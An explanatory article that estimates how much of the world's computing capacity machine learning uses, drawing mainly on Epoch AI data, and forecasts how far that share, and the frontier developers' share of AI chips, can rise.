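# How much of the world's computing goes to machine learning, and how far that share can rise

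## What the share measures and why it cannot rise forever

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which developers fit a program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. It needs computing power at two stages. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computation per request, but every request adds to the total. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The world's total computing capacity has grown more slowly, so machine learning now uses a larger share of it.

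Machine learning's share of the world's computing cannot pass 100%. Once the share stops rising, the computing power used for machine learning can grow only as fast as the world's total. Forecasters disagree about how large the share is now, how far it can rise, and what will change when it reaches its limit. Some of the disagreement is about factories and budgets, and some arises because they use the same name for different measures.

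### Three fractions

In this field, "compute" can mean the computing power of a chip, a data centre or a country, measured in operations per second, or the total number of operations in a training run.

The machine-learning share is the fraction of the world's total computing capacity that machine learning uses. That total includes all computing hardware, from phones, laptops and games consoles to bank servers, scientific supercomputers and the AI chips in data centres.

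The frontier share is the fraction of AI compute that the developers of the most capable models use, whether they own the chips or rent them. AI compute is a much smaller denominator, the combined capacity of the specialised data-centre chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others build for machine learning. Chip ownership is a poor measure of use because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google and Meta own large fleets that only partly serve their AI laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

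The training-run share is the fraction of AI compute that the largest single training run occupies, and it is probably small. Epoch AI's figure for xAI's model Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If a run of that size lasted 100 days and its chips averaged a fifth of their rated speed, it would occupy the equivalent of about 146,000 Nvidia H100 processors. That is about 1% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, on the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Most of a frontier company's chips answer users' requests or run experiments instead. Epoch AI estimates that experiments and other research took more of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 than the final training runs did.

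The largest run is part of one company's fleet, which is part of AI compute, which is part of the world total. (These levels don't nest perfectly, because some machine learning runs on phones and ordinary servers.) A limit at one level is therefore not a limit at the others. A company could double its largest run without new chips by pausing its experiments. Frontier developers could take over chips that now rank advertisements, which would raise the frontier share and leave the machine-learning share unchanged. The claim that AI is about to run out of room has no definite meaning unless we know which total its share is measured against.

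### The unit changes the answer

A share also needs a unit. The usual candidates are operations, silicon area, electricity and money.

Most published estimates of AI compute count operations, in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines a chip's H100e value as the 8-bit operations per second listed on its specification sheet, divided by the 1,979 trillion listed for an Nvidia H100. The table gives approximate values for five chips, from Epoch AI's chip sales data.

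| Chip | H100e per chip | Rated power (watts) | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 700 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia A100 (the H100's predecessor) | 0.32 | 400 | $12,000 |
| Nvidia H20 (a weaker version for China) | 0.15 | 400 | $12,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | 750 | $12,500 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 500 | $4,000 |

If the world's only chips were a million H100s and a million Trainium2s, the Trainium2s would account for 40% of the operations and 42% of the electricity, but only 14% of the spending. With a million H20s in their place, the shares would be 13%, 36% and 32%. The Trainium2s' share of spending is low partly because *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses an outside estimate of what the chip costs Amazon, which designs it, whereas the price of an H100 includes Nvidia's profit.

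Growth rates also depend on the unit. OpenAI's fleet roughly tripled each year in 2024 and 2025 when measured by electricity, but roughly quadrupled when measured by operations, because newer chips do more work per watt. An electricity figure may cover only the computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI allows for the whole-building figure to be 1.1 to 1.7 times the equipment figure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI compute draws tens of gigawatts worldwide.

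Operations per second depend on the number format, even though they look like the most exact unit. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reports, from limited data, that chips run roughly ten times faster with 16-bit arithmetic on dedicated circuits than with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. If AI chips rated at 16 bits have the same total capacity as all other computers rated at 32 bits, machine learning's share is 50%. If the AI chips are rated at 32 bits too, the share drops to 9% for the same hardware.

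Rated speed also leaves out memory and the links between chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI clusters, lists this as a limitation, noting that theoretical performance need not match usefulness for large training runs. The gap can be wide for inference. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts one year's growth in capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) at 4.6×, against 2.6× for 8-bit operations. The first figure is based on a new index that, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, compares hardware by memory and inter-chip communication as well as speed.

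Silicon area is the natural unit for measuring how much chip production machine learning might take over, because a factory that makes phone processors on an advanced process could in time make AI chips on the same equipment. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario website, uses a related unit, the capacity of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It considers a case in which half of that capacity goes to AI chips. That figure is only an assumption, but a ceiling well below 100% is more realistic than 100%, because people will keep buying phones and ordinary servers.

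### Installed stock and new production

The share can be measured for the installed stock (all chips in operation on a given date) or for new production (the chips made in a given period). The two shares would be close in a slow-growing industry, but Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which implies that about two-thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old. Retirements matter little so far because chips probably work for three to six years, according to Epoch AI.

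The stock and the flow also grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that total AI compute has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, and that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. These figures are consistent because they cover different periods, and because the stock keeps growing quickly for a while after growth in additions slows.

Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. A company with 3 million H100e in operation has 15%, 19% or 25% of the world's AI compute, depending on the total used.

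### What counts as machine learning

Recommender systems, the models that choose the next video or advertisement, belong in the machine-learning share and in AI compute but not in the frontier share. At Meta they are large transformers, the same type of network that chatbots use, and outside analysts quoted by Epoch AI thought they used about half of the company's AI chips in mid-2025. However, Epoch AI concedes that it cannot cleanly separate frontier work at Google and Meta from work that supports their advertising.

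Phones are harder to classify. A modern phone processor contains a block of circuits for neural networks, which sharpens photographs and transcribes speech. One could count the block, the whole chip or neither. The block takes up a modest part of the silicon but may supply most of the phone's rated 8-bit speed, so the result again depends on the unit chosen. Epoch AI leaves consumer, gaming and car chips out of its sales data. This makes its measure of AI compute fairly well defined, but it omits some of the computing that machine learning uses.

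A laptop that stays shut for twenty hours a day counts in full towards the world's computing capacity but does little computing. As an invented example, suppose that AI chips make up 30% of capacity and work 60% of the time, while all other machines work 5% of the time. AI chips then perform 84% of the operations. Idle capacity does not necessarily give machine learning room to grow, since developers cannot readily train a frontier model on millions of scattered laptops with slow connections between them.

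Bitcoin mining chips compute only one mathematical function. They do no floating-point arithmetic, so they add nothing to a count of floating-point operations, but they add a good deal to computing's electricity use. Operators cannot run machine learning on these chips, but they can reuse the buildings and grid connections for it. Many of the graphics cards once used to mine other currencies, however, can run machine-learning models.

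There is no single correct set of choices, but a forecast needs to use the same set for the present share, the ceiling and both growth rates.

### From a share to a date

Call the quantity of interest the part, for example the computing power that machine learning uses, and call the quantity it belongs to the total. The part equals the total multiplied by the share, and so the same holds for their growth:

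growth factor of the part = growth factor of the total × growth factor of the share

If machine learning computing grows 4× in a year and the world's total computing grows 3×, machine learning's share grows by a factor of 4/3, or about 1.33×. If the share cannot grow, machine learning computing can grow only as fast as the total.

Frontier training runs have grown about 5× a year and AI compute about 3.3×, over slightly different periods, so the largest runs have grown about 1.5× a year relative to the total. Some of that may come from longer runs rather than more chips, since the 5× refers to total operations. Epoch AI reports that the record for capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is also about 3.3× a year, so the largest site has not grown relative to the total.

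With constant growth rates, the share after a number of years is the present share multiplied by the ratio of the two growth factors, once for each year. Setting this equal to the ceiling and taking logarithms gives the time until the share arrives there:

T = ln(ceiling / present share) / ln(growth of part / growth of total)

The fraction inside the first logarithm is the headroom, the factor by which the share can still rise. With a present share of 20%, a ceiling of 100% and growth factors of 4 and 3, the headroom is 5 and T is 5.6 years.

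The wait depends on the logarithm of the headroom, so large errors in the headroom have a limited effect. In this example, each halving of the headroom shortens the wait by 2.4 years, so a ceiling of 50% instead of 100% gives a wait of 3.2 years. The wait is more sensitive to the growth rates. If the total grows 3.3× instead of 3×, the wait is 8.4 years; if it grows 2.5×, the wait is 3.4 years. The recent growth rate is 3.3× for the stock of AI compute and 2.5× for new production. A forecaster who compares the growth of a company's stock with the growth of new production, instead of comparing stock with stock, can therefore predict that the share will reach its ceiling five years too early.

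### One example, worked two ways

The formula assumes that the total keeps growing at its old rate however fast the part grows. The result depends mostly on that assumption, as a simple illustration shows. Its starting numbers are based on an example that Epoch AI uses for the two largest independent developers, in which a part with 20% of the total grows 4× a year while the total grows 3×. The illustration is not a forecast.

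In the first version, producers can expand the total only 3× a year. In the second, everything outside the part keeps growing at its initial rate of 2.75× a year. The two versions start out identical, because 20% growing 4× and 80% growing 2.75× make a total that grows 3×.

| Years from start | Share, if the total grows 3× a year | Share, if the remainder grows 2.75× a year | Total's growth over the next year, second version |
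|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 3.0× |
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 3.1× |
| 2 | 36% | 35% | 3.2× |
| 3 | 47% | 43% | 3.3× |
| 4 | 63% | 53% | 3.4× |
| 5 | 84% | 62% | 3.5× |

In the first version the share reaches 100% after 5.6 years. Other users' capacity grows 2.75× in the first year but only 1.3× in the fifth. It peaks after about 4.8 years, when the part has 79% of the stock and absorbs all new production. From then on, the part can keep up its 4× growth only by taking machines from other users, whose capacity falls to nothing within ten months.

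In the second version the share follows an S-curve. It climbs quickly through the middle, then flattens, reaching 91% after ten years and never reaching 100%. After five years, machine learning's computing is 1,024 times its starting size in both versions, but the total is 36% larger in the second because the world has made more than three times as much computing for everyone else.

Both versions end with the part and the total growing at the same rate, as the identity requires once the share stops rising. In the first, the part's growth must slow from 4× a year to 3×, so it doubles every 7.6 months instead of every 6. In the second, the total's growth speeds up towards 4× a year. Both are consistent with a ceiling, and which one happens depends on whether the producers of chips, buildings and electricity can increase supply to meet the extra demand, or whether a new machine for one user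 means one fewer for another.

The private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity is a real example closer to the second version. According to Epoch AI, it rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while private clusters grew 2.7× a year and public ones 1.8×. At those rates the total was growing about 2.2× a year in 2019, and the time-to-ceiling formula would have put the private share at 100% in 2023. But public clusters kept growing, and the total's growth sped up to about 2.5× a year by 2025. An S-curve with these average rates fits only loosely, since it would have reached 88% rather than 80%, but the time-to-ceiling formula was much further off.

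This precedent is weaker for the machine-learning share than for the other two. If frontier developers come to use all AI compute, AI compute can still grow faster by drawing factory capacity, memory chips and electricity away from other products, which raises the machine-learning share. Once the machine-learning share reaches its ceiling, there is no larger pool of computing to draw on. The total can then grow faster only if the world builds chip factories and power stations more quickly than before, or gets more computing out of each one.

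## How much of the world's computing machine learning uses now

Researchers can estimate the capacity of AI chips fairly well, because a few companies sell nearly all of them and the largest seller reports its revenue in detail. Phones, laptops, graphics cards and ordinary servers come from many makers, and estimates of their combined capacity differ by orders of magnitude. Machine learning's share of the world's rated capacity at the end of 2025 could therefore have been from about 10% to 80%, depending on the number format and on how fast the other machines are. Machine learning probably made up a larger share of the operations that computers actually performed.

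### Counting AI chips

Nvidia does not regularly publish how many AI chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. In an early version of the method, it took the $111 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business earned between early 2022 and mid-2024, attributed 80% to 85% of it to AI chips, and divided that portion by the price of a chip. This gave roughly 3 million H100s or their equivalent.

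The current version, explained in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, repeats the calculation for each quarter and chip model. It starts with Nvidia's reported revenue from computing products, excluding networking equipment. That revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives told investors. For example, they said the new Blackwell generation made up nearly 70% of computing revenue in the spring of 2025. Epoch AI then divides each model's revenue by an average price from press reports and analysts, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024.

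The assumed price per chip has a large effect on the estimated number of chips. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the Hopper generation, which consists mainly of the H100 and H200. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents, so if Huang's round numbers are exact, the model is too low by about 0.9 million H100 equivalents, or about 5% of all the AI compute sold by then.

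The estimates for other companies rest on weaker evidence. Google buys its TPU chips through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements and divides it by a chip price estimated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon it relies mainly on one disclosure by the company about its Trainium2 chip, and for Huawei on outside analysts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals that mostly extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate, and names Amazon's figures as the least certain. Errors in Amazon's figures have a limited effect on the total, because AMD, Amazon and Huawei together shipped less than 0.6 million of the roughly 4.5 million H100e that Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists for the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia accounted for 2.96 million and Google for 0.98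 million.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported in January 2026 that total worldwide sales of AI chips had reached more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). In May, Epoch AI put sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. The May figure covers all of 2025, while the January data for Nvidia and Google stopped around the end of October, so the difference does not show growth during the spring of 2026.

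On Epoch AI's central estimate, 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, enough for 3.2 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second.

Epoch AI's chip-by-chip data end in December 2025, so any later total is an extrapolation. Epoch AI gives the trend of 3.3× a year a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. In May, it reasoned that spending was growing about 70% a year and that a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, which suggested growth of two to three times in 2026. At two to three times a year, chip makers would have sold between 34 and 46 million H100e by the end of September 2026.

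### Counting everything else

The most detailed inventory of the world's computing covers 1986 to 2007. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) draws on about 300 sources for computing hardware and measures its capacity in instructions per second. This capacity is the maximum that the installed machines could do, whether or not anyone was using them (López and Hilbert, 2012, *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity*).

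Their total for 2007 was 1.96 × 10²⁰ instructions per second. Only 3% of that came from general-purpose computers, which they defined to include personal computers, servers, supercomputers, games consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators. The other 97% came from chips that do one job inside another device, such as signal processors in modems and CD players, microcontrollers in cars and microwave ovens, and above all graphics processors. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) gives the same project's better-known figure, which counts only general-purpose computers and is therefore 30 times smaller. It put their capacity in 2007 at 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second, growing 58% a year.

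Extrapolating from 2007 does not give a usable total for 2025. The full total grew by an average of 81% a year over the period of the survey. Another 18 years at that rate would bring it to about 9 × 10²⁴, of which AI chips would make up 0.4%. But that total is equivalent to about half an H100 for every person on Earth, so growth must have slowed a great deal. Extrapolating only the general-purpose figure, at 58% a year, gives 2.4 × 10²², which is less than the capacity of the AI chips alone. The survey also measures computing in instructions, which are not the same unit as 8-bit operations.

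Later estimates rely on shortcuts. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, worked from hardware prices, assumed that machines last about three years, and after adjustments estimated 7.5 × 10¹⁹ to 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second. It then raised the lower bound to 2 × 10²⁰, because the original was below Hilbert and López's total for 2007 and capacity was very unlikely to have fallen since. Another of the project's pages, *Global computing capacity*, quotes a guess by the researcher Vipul Naik of 10²² to 10²⁴ if every computer ran at full capacity. The top of Naik's range is 5,000 times AI Impacts' revised lower bound.

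AI Impacts has also estimated the capacity of all graphics processors and TPUs, using consulting firms' figures for the size of the market. Its best guess is about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, with bounds of 1.4 × 10²¹ and 7.8 × 10²¹. AI Impacts compares this with the training of PaLM, a language model that Google released in 2022, so the estimate is for a time shortly before sales of AI chips rose sharply. Most of the capacity was probably in graphics cards for gaming.

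The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources*, a newsletter article from 2023, is narrower than its title. It leaves out phones, tablets and personal computers, on the ground that nobody could easily put them to work on one problem, and it leaves out servers in private data centres. Its main inputs are these, in 64-bit operations per second:

- The 500 fastest supercomputers had a combined speed of 5.2 × 10¹⁸.
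- Thirty million servers in public clouds, at half a trillion each, made 1.5 × 10¹⁹. The author calls the number of servers "a wild guess".
- Older graphics processors in the cloud added up to 10¹⁹.
- The 550,000 H100s that Nvidia expected to ship in 2023 would add 1.4 × 10¹⁹.

On these figures, the new H100s would make up 36% of the cloud's capacity. The article then repeats the comparison for 32-bit arithmetic, using the speed of the H100's matrix circuits, which do the multiplications that neural networks need. By this measure, the H100s supply about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second and the existing machines 5 × 10¹⁹, so the H100s' share rises to 89%. This overstates the change, because the older A100s also have matrix circuits and the article leaves out their extra speed. Even so, the choice of arithmetic affects the share much more than any plausible error in the number of H100s would.

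Two recent estimates, both presented as rough guesses, cover all devices. The economist Brad DeLong (2026), in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, supposes that his own machines, at about 100 trillion operations per second, have a hundred-millionth of the world's computing capability. The world total would then be 10²² operations per second, a third of what Epoch AI's figures imply for AI chips alone at 8 bits. An undated blog post, *the singularity*, estimates that all devices, including phones, are equivalent to 30 million H100s. If the post describes the end of 2025, AI chips supply about half of that total.

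### A calculation with slow and fast cases

None of these totals is good enough to use as the denominator for Epoch AI's figure, so the share has to be estimated from device counts and speeds. The counts are more reliable than the speeds. ICTbusiness' *2026 to Witness Unprecedented Buildout in the Data Center Space* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 6.2 billion PCs, tablets and mobile phones would be in use in 2021.

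The average speed of these 6.2 billion devices is very uncertain. DeLong's guess implies about one trillion operations per second for each person in the world. TechRadar's *The 1000 TOPS consumer* reports a much higher estimate from the market researcher Futuresource, in which the average user already carries hundreds of trillions of operations per second across several devices. If 4 billion people had 100 trillion each, their devices would have more than twelve times the capacity of all AI chips in operation. Futuresource's estimate more likely describes people who own recent premium devices, since many of the 6.2 billion are old or cheap phones.

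The table assumes that personal devices average 1 trillion 8-bit operations per second in the slow case and 10 trillion in the fast case, and a tenth of those speeds for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. For graphics cards, it treats AI Impacts' lower and upper bounds as 32-bit speeds, and the fast 8-bit case multiplies the upper bound by ten to allow for matrix circuits. The slow case uses The Chip Letter's figure of 30 million servers, and the fast case assumes 100 million. A server does twice as many operations per second each time the length of the numbers halves. The table also assumes 100 million games consoles, each performing 5 trillion operations per second in the slow case and 10 trillion (32-bit) or 20 trillion (8-bit) in the fast case.

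| Capacity at the end of 2025, in 10²¹ operations per second | 8-bit, other machines slow | 8-bit, other machines fast | 32-bit, other machines slow | 32-bit, other machines fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, tablets and PCs | 6.2 | 62 | 0.62 | 6.2 |
| Graphics cards | 1.4 | 78 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Games consoles | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary servers | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| All other machines | 8.2 | 142 | 2.6 | 15 |
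| AI chips (16 million H100e) | 32 | 32 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **Machine-learning share** | **79%** | **18%** | **38%** | **10%** |

The AI chips are 95% slower in the 32-bit columns than in the 8-bit columns. Their matrix circuits make them ten times as fast at 16 bits as at 32 bits, and 8-bit arithmetic doubles that speed. Other machines slow down less because many of them have no matrix circuits. The 8-bit columns are closer to how AI developers use their chips, while the 32-bit columns are closer to the speed a general-purpose program could get from the same hardware.

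Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from graphics cards and from the neural-network circuits in phones. Ordinary servers, which run banks, shops and most websites, add little because they supply less than 1% of the total in every column. The lag between sale and installation also matters less here than it seemed to for AI compute alone. If 12 million H100e are in operation instead of 16 million, the 8-bit shares drop from 79% to 74% and from 18% to 14%.

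The calculation counts all AI chips as machine learning and no other chips. This leaves out some machine learning, because hobbyists and researchers run models on gaming cards, and a phone's neural circuits do little besides machine learning. In the fast 8-bit case, counting all the capacity of phones, tablets and PCs as machine learning would raise the share from 18% to 54%.

The table also describes the end of 2025, and the number of AI chips has grown since. If the AI chip capacity in operation grew 1.7 to 2.3 times by the end of September 2026, in line with the extrapolation for sales, and the capacity of other machines stayed the same, the 8-bit range would rise from 18–79% to 27–90%.

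Counting only new hardware avoids the problem of old phones. The consultancy Deloitte expected sales of more than 260 million PCs and 1.24 billion smartphones in 2025. If the average new device performs 5 to 20 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the year's phones and PCs added between 0.75 × 10²² and 3 × 10²² operations per second. Chip makers sold AI chips equivalent to about 13 million H100s, which added 2.6 × 10²². AI chips therefore made up between 47% and 78% of the combined new capacity. Including new graphics cards and consoles would lower both figures.

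### Idle machines and electricity

Naik guessed that the world's computers were performing 10²⁰ to 10²² operations per second, about 1% of their full capacity of 10²² to 10²⁴. If AI chips average a fifth of their rated speed and all the other machines in the table run at 1% of theirs, machine learning accounts for between 82% and 99% of all operations, measured at 8 bits. If the other machines run at 5%, the range is 47% to 94%.

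Naik's figure is a guess and may predate the widespread use of AI chips, but the direction of the effect is fairly clear. Data-centre operators pay tens of thousands of dollars for an AI chip, so they have a strong reason to keep it busy, whereas phone owners don't mind if their phones sit idle.

Electricity use is a useful check because idle machines draw little power. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the chips in its data would draw over 10 GW at their maximum ratings, about twice the average consumption of New York City. According to Epoch AI, servers, networks and cooling roughly double this, so the total at full load is about 20 GW. If the chips average 60% of their maximum draw, the total is about 12 GW.

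There is no comparable count for other machines, but their electricity use can be roughly estimated. If the 6.2 billion personal devices draw an average of 1 to 5 watts each over the year, including the hours when they are off, they use 6 to 31 GW. Thirty to 100 million ordinary servers, at 400 watts each including cooling, would use another 12 to 40 GW. Under these assumptions, machine learning uses between 14% and 52% of computing's electricity.

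Ordinary servers do a negligible share of the operations in the first table, but here they use more power than AI chips in the high case and well over half as much in the low case. AI chips do far more operations per joule, so a measure based on operations gives them much more weight.

AI computing still uses only 0.3% to 0.6% of the world's electricity, or 12 to 20 GW out of an average of about 3,500 GW. This share is relevant to whether power stations can supply further growth. It does not measure how far machine learning could displace other computing, because most electricity goes to uses other than computing, such as heating, motors, lighting and industry.

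### Revenue and unit counts

Revenue figures are the most up to date. Gartner (2026) forecast in August that chip companies' revenue would be $1,555 billion in 2026 and that AI data centres would account for 36.5% of it, or about $568 billion. It expects the share to pass 53% by 2030.

Epoch AI lists about 2.7 million AI chips for the third quarter of 2025, which amount to 3.9 million H100e and cost about $51 billion at typical purchase prices. That is about 25% of the average quarterly semiconductor revenue for 2025, which was $202 billion based on Gartner's annual total of $809 billion. This percentage is not strictly comparable with Gartner's own figure for AI's share, because Gartner's category also includes other chips, such as the ordinary processors and networking silicon in an AI data centre.

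A common claim is that AI chips make up less than 0.2% of all chips sold but bring in half the industry's revenue. The News International's *Global semiconductor market set to pass $1tn in 2026* gives both figures without a source. They match the figures in Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook*, whose endnotes show how Deloitte reached them.

Deloitte's 0.2% appears to be an arithmetic error. Deloitte started from a report that the leading AI chip maker had secured about 800,000 wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, for its main chip in 2026. At 20 chips per wafer, this gives 16 million chips. Deloitte assumed that the company has 80% of the market, which brings the total to 20 million AI chips, and compared this with an estimated 1.05 trillion chips of every kind sold in 2025. Twenty million is about 0.002% of 1.05 trillion, so "less than 0.2%" is true, but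 the share is about a hundred times smaller than that limit. The estimate of 20 million looks reasonable, since Epoch AI's figure of 2.7 million chips in one quarter of 2025 corresponds to about 11 million a year.

The claim that AI chips would bring in about half of chip revenue was a forecast, and it quickly became outdated. Deloitte first forecast about $300 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026. In December 2025, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, the industry's statistics body, raised its forecast for all chips by $175 billion, to $975 billion. Deloitte attributed the whole increase to AI and raised its own forecast to about $500 billion. Gartner's later estimate for AI data centres is similar, but its total for the industry is 60% higher, so the share is lower.

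Memory accounts for most of the higher total. Gartner expects memory revenue to rise from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026, and revenue from all other chips to rise only 22%. Much of the increase in memory revenue comes from higher prices, which buyers of phones and laptops also pay. When the memory in a phone becomes more expensive, revenue outside AI rises and AI's share of revenue falls, even if no more chips are made. Revenue was already growing faster than physical output in 2025, when, according to Deloitte, chip revenue grew 22% but shipments of silicon wafers grew only 5.4%.

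AI chips are also expensive for the amount of factory capacity they use. Deloitte notes that they take up only a small part of manufacturing capacity, and its figures imply an average price of $25,000 for an AI chip, compared with 74 cents across all chips. Their share of chip revenue is therefore a poor guide to how many more AI chips existing factories could make.

### How much room each measure leaves

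The table gives the headroom under a ceiling of 100%. Under a ceiling of 50%, each figure is half as large, and a figure below 1 means the share has already passed the ceiling.

| Measure | Machine-learning share | Headroom to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Rated capacity, 8-bit (end of 2025) | 18–79% | 1.3–5.5× |
| Rated capacity, 32-bit (end of 2025) | 10–38% | 2.6–10.5× |
| Operations performed, other machines at 1% of capacity | 82–99% | 1.0–1.2× |
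| Electricity used by computing | 14–52% | 1.9–7× |
| Chip revenue (2026 forecast) | 36.5% | 2.7× |

Measured by operations performed, AI's share has almost no room to rise, but this is the least useful of the five measures for forecasting. AI compute could grow tenfold while other computing stayed the same, and the share would only move closer to 100%. Unit counts, by contrast, overstate the room for growth. AI chips are 0.002% of all chips, so their share could in theory rise about 50,000-fold, but that would mean replacing even the 74-cent chips in washing machines with $25,000 processors.

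Gartner's forecast implies that AI's share of revenue will grow 1.45× in the four years to 2030, about 10% a year. That is slow compared with the growth of AI compute, partly because the price of an operation is falling, so each dollar of revenue represents more computing.

The two cases for 8-bit capacity differ by a factor of 17 in how much computing the rest of the world has, but a few years of growth could make up the difference. If AI compute keeps tripling each year, as it did in 2025, while all other computing grows 20% a year, the ratio of AI compute to everything else will grow 2.5× a year and take 3.1 years to grow seventeenfold. If machine learning had 18% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, it would then reach 79% early in 2029.

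## The view that the room for growth will run out within a few years

The best-developed version of this view concerns the frontier share, the fraction of AI compute that the developers of the most capable models use. In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that these developers used less than half of the world's AI compute, but that their use was growing faster than the total. If both keep growing at these rates, they will use most AI compute within a few years, and after that their use can grow only as fast as the total.

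No leading developer publishes a full count of the chips it uses, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from electricity figures, spending reports and its own analysis of large data centres. It revised its estimates in September 2026 and added error ranges.

### How many chips each company uses

According to OpenAI, the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW a year after that. To convert capacity into computing power, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network equipment. A newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. A 1.9 GW fleet would therefore equal 1.3 million H100 equivalents if it held only H100s, and 2.3 million if it held only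 GB200s. The estimated mix gives 1.74 million.

At market rental prices, OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 gives a similar figure of 1.64 million. The main doubt is whether OpenAI's electricity figures cover only computing equipment or whole buildings. If they cover whole buildings, which Epoch AI gives a 10% chance, the estimate falls to just over 1 million.

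The main evidence for Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates from this figure that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e, assuming that about half the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's latest. A total above a million is plausible, because one Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e and Anthropic was probably its only large user. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on computing in 2025, while according to the memo it had about 75% as much electrical capacity. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, or the memo's figure could be too high.

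The estimate for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the most reliable because its parent company, SpaceX, has disclosed most of the chip numbers for its two Colossus sites near Memphis, Tennessee. Those sites had about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The company also rents some chips elsewhere.

Google and Meta say much less about how they divide their chips. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, with perhaps 3.4 million in operation. According to its finance chief, about half of its machine-learning computing went to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that work on Gemini and other models from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. That gives DeepMind 46% of the fleet, but the true figure could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

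Meta divides its computing between Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds its frontier models, and its recommender systems. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the lab gets 52% of Meta's 1.7 million H100e in operation, with a range of 33% to 81%. Epoch AI based this estimate on scattered remarks by executives and analysts, and acknowledges that it is rough.

The table combines the year-end estimates from the methodology with the medians in Epoch AI's announcement.

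| Developer | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.0× |
| All five | 1.47 | 6.13 | about 5–7.5 | 4.2× |

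The interval in the last row assumes that the errors in the five estimates are independent.

The five developers together used 38% of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, with a range of about 31% to 47%. Even if every estimate were at the top of its interval, the share would be 55%.

The share rises to about 47% if chips take two quarters to install, because only about 12 million H100e would have been running at that point. A simple division gives 51%, but it does not account for the delay also reducing the number of chips that Google and Meta had in operation.

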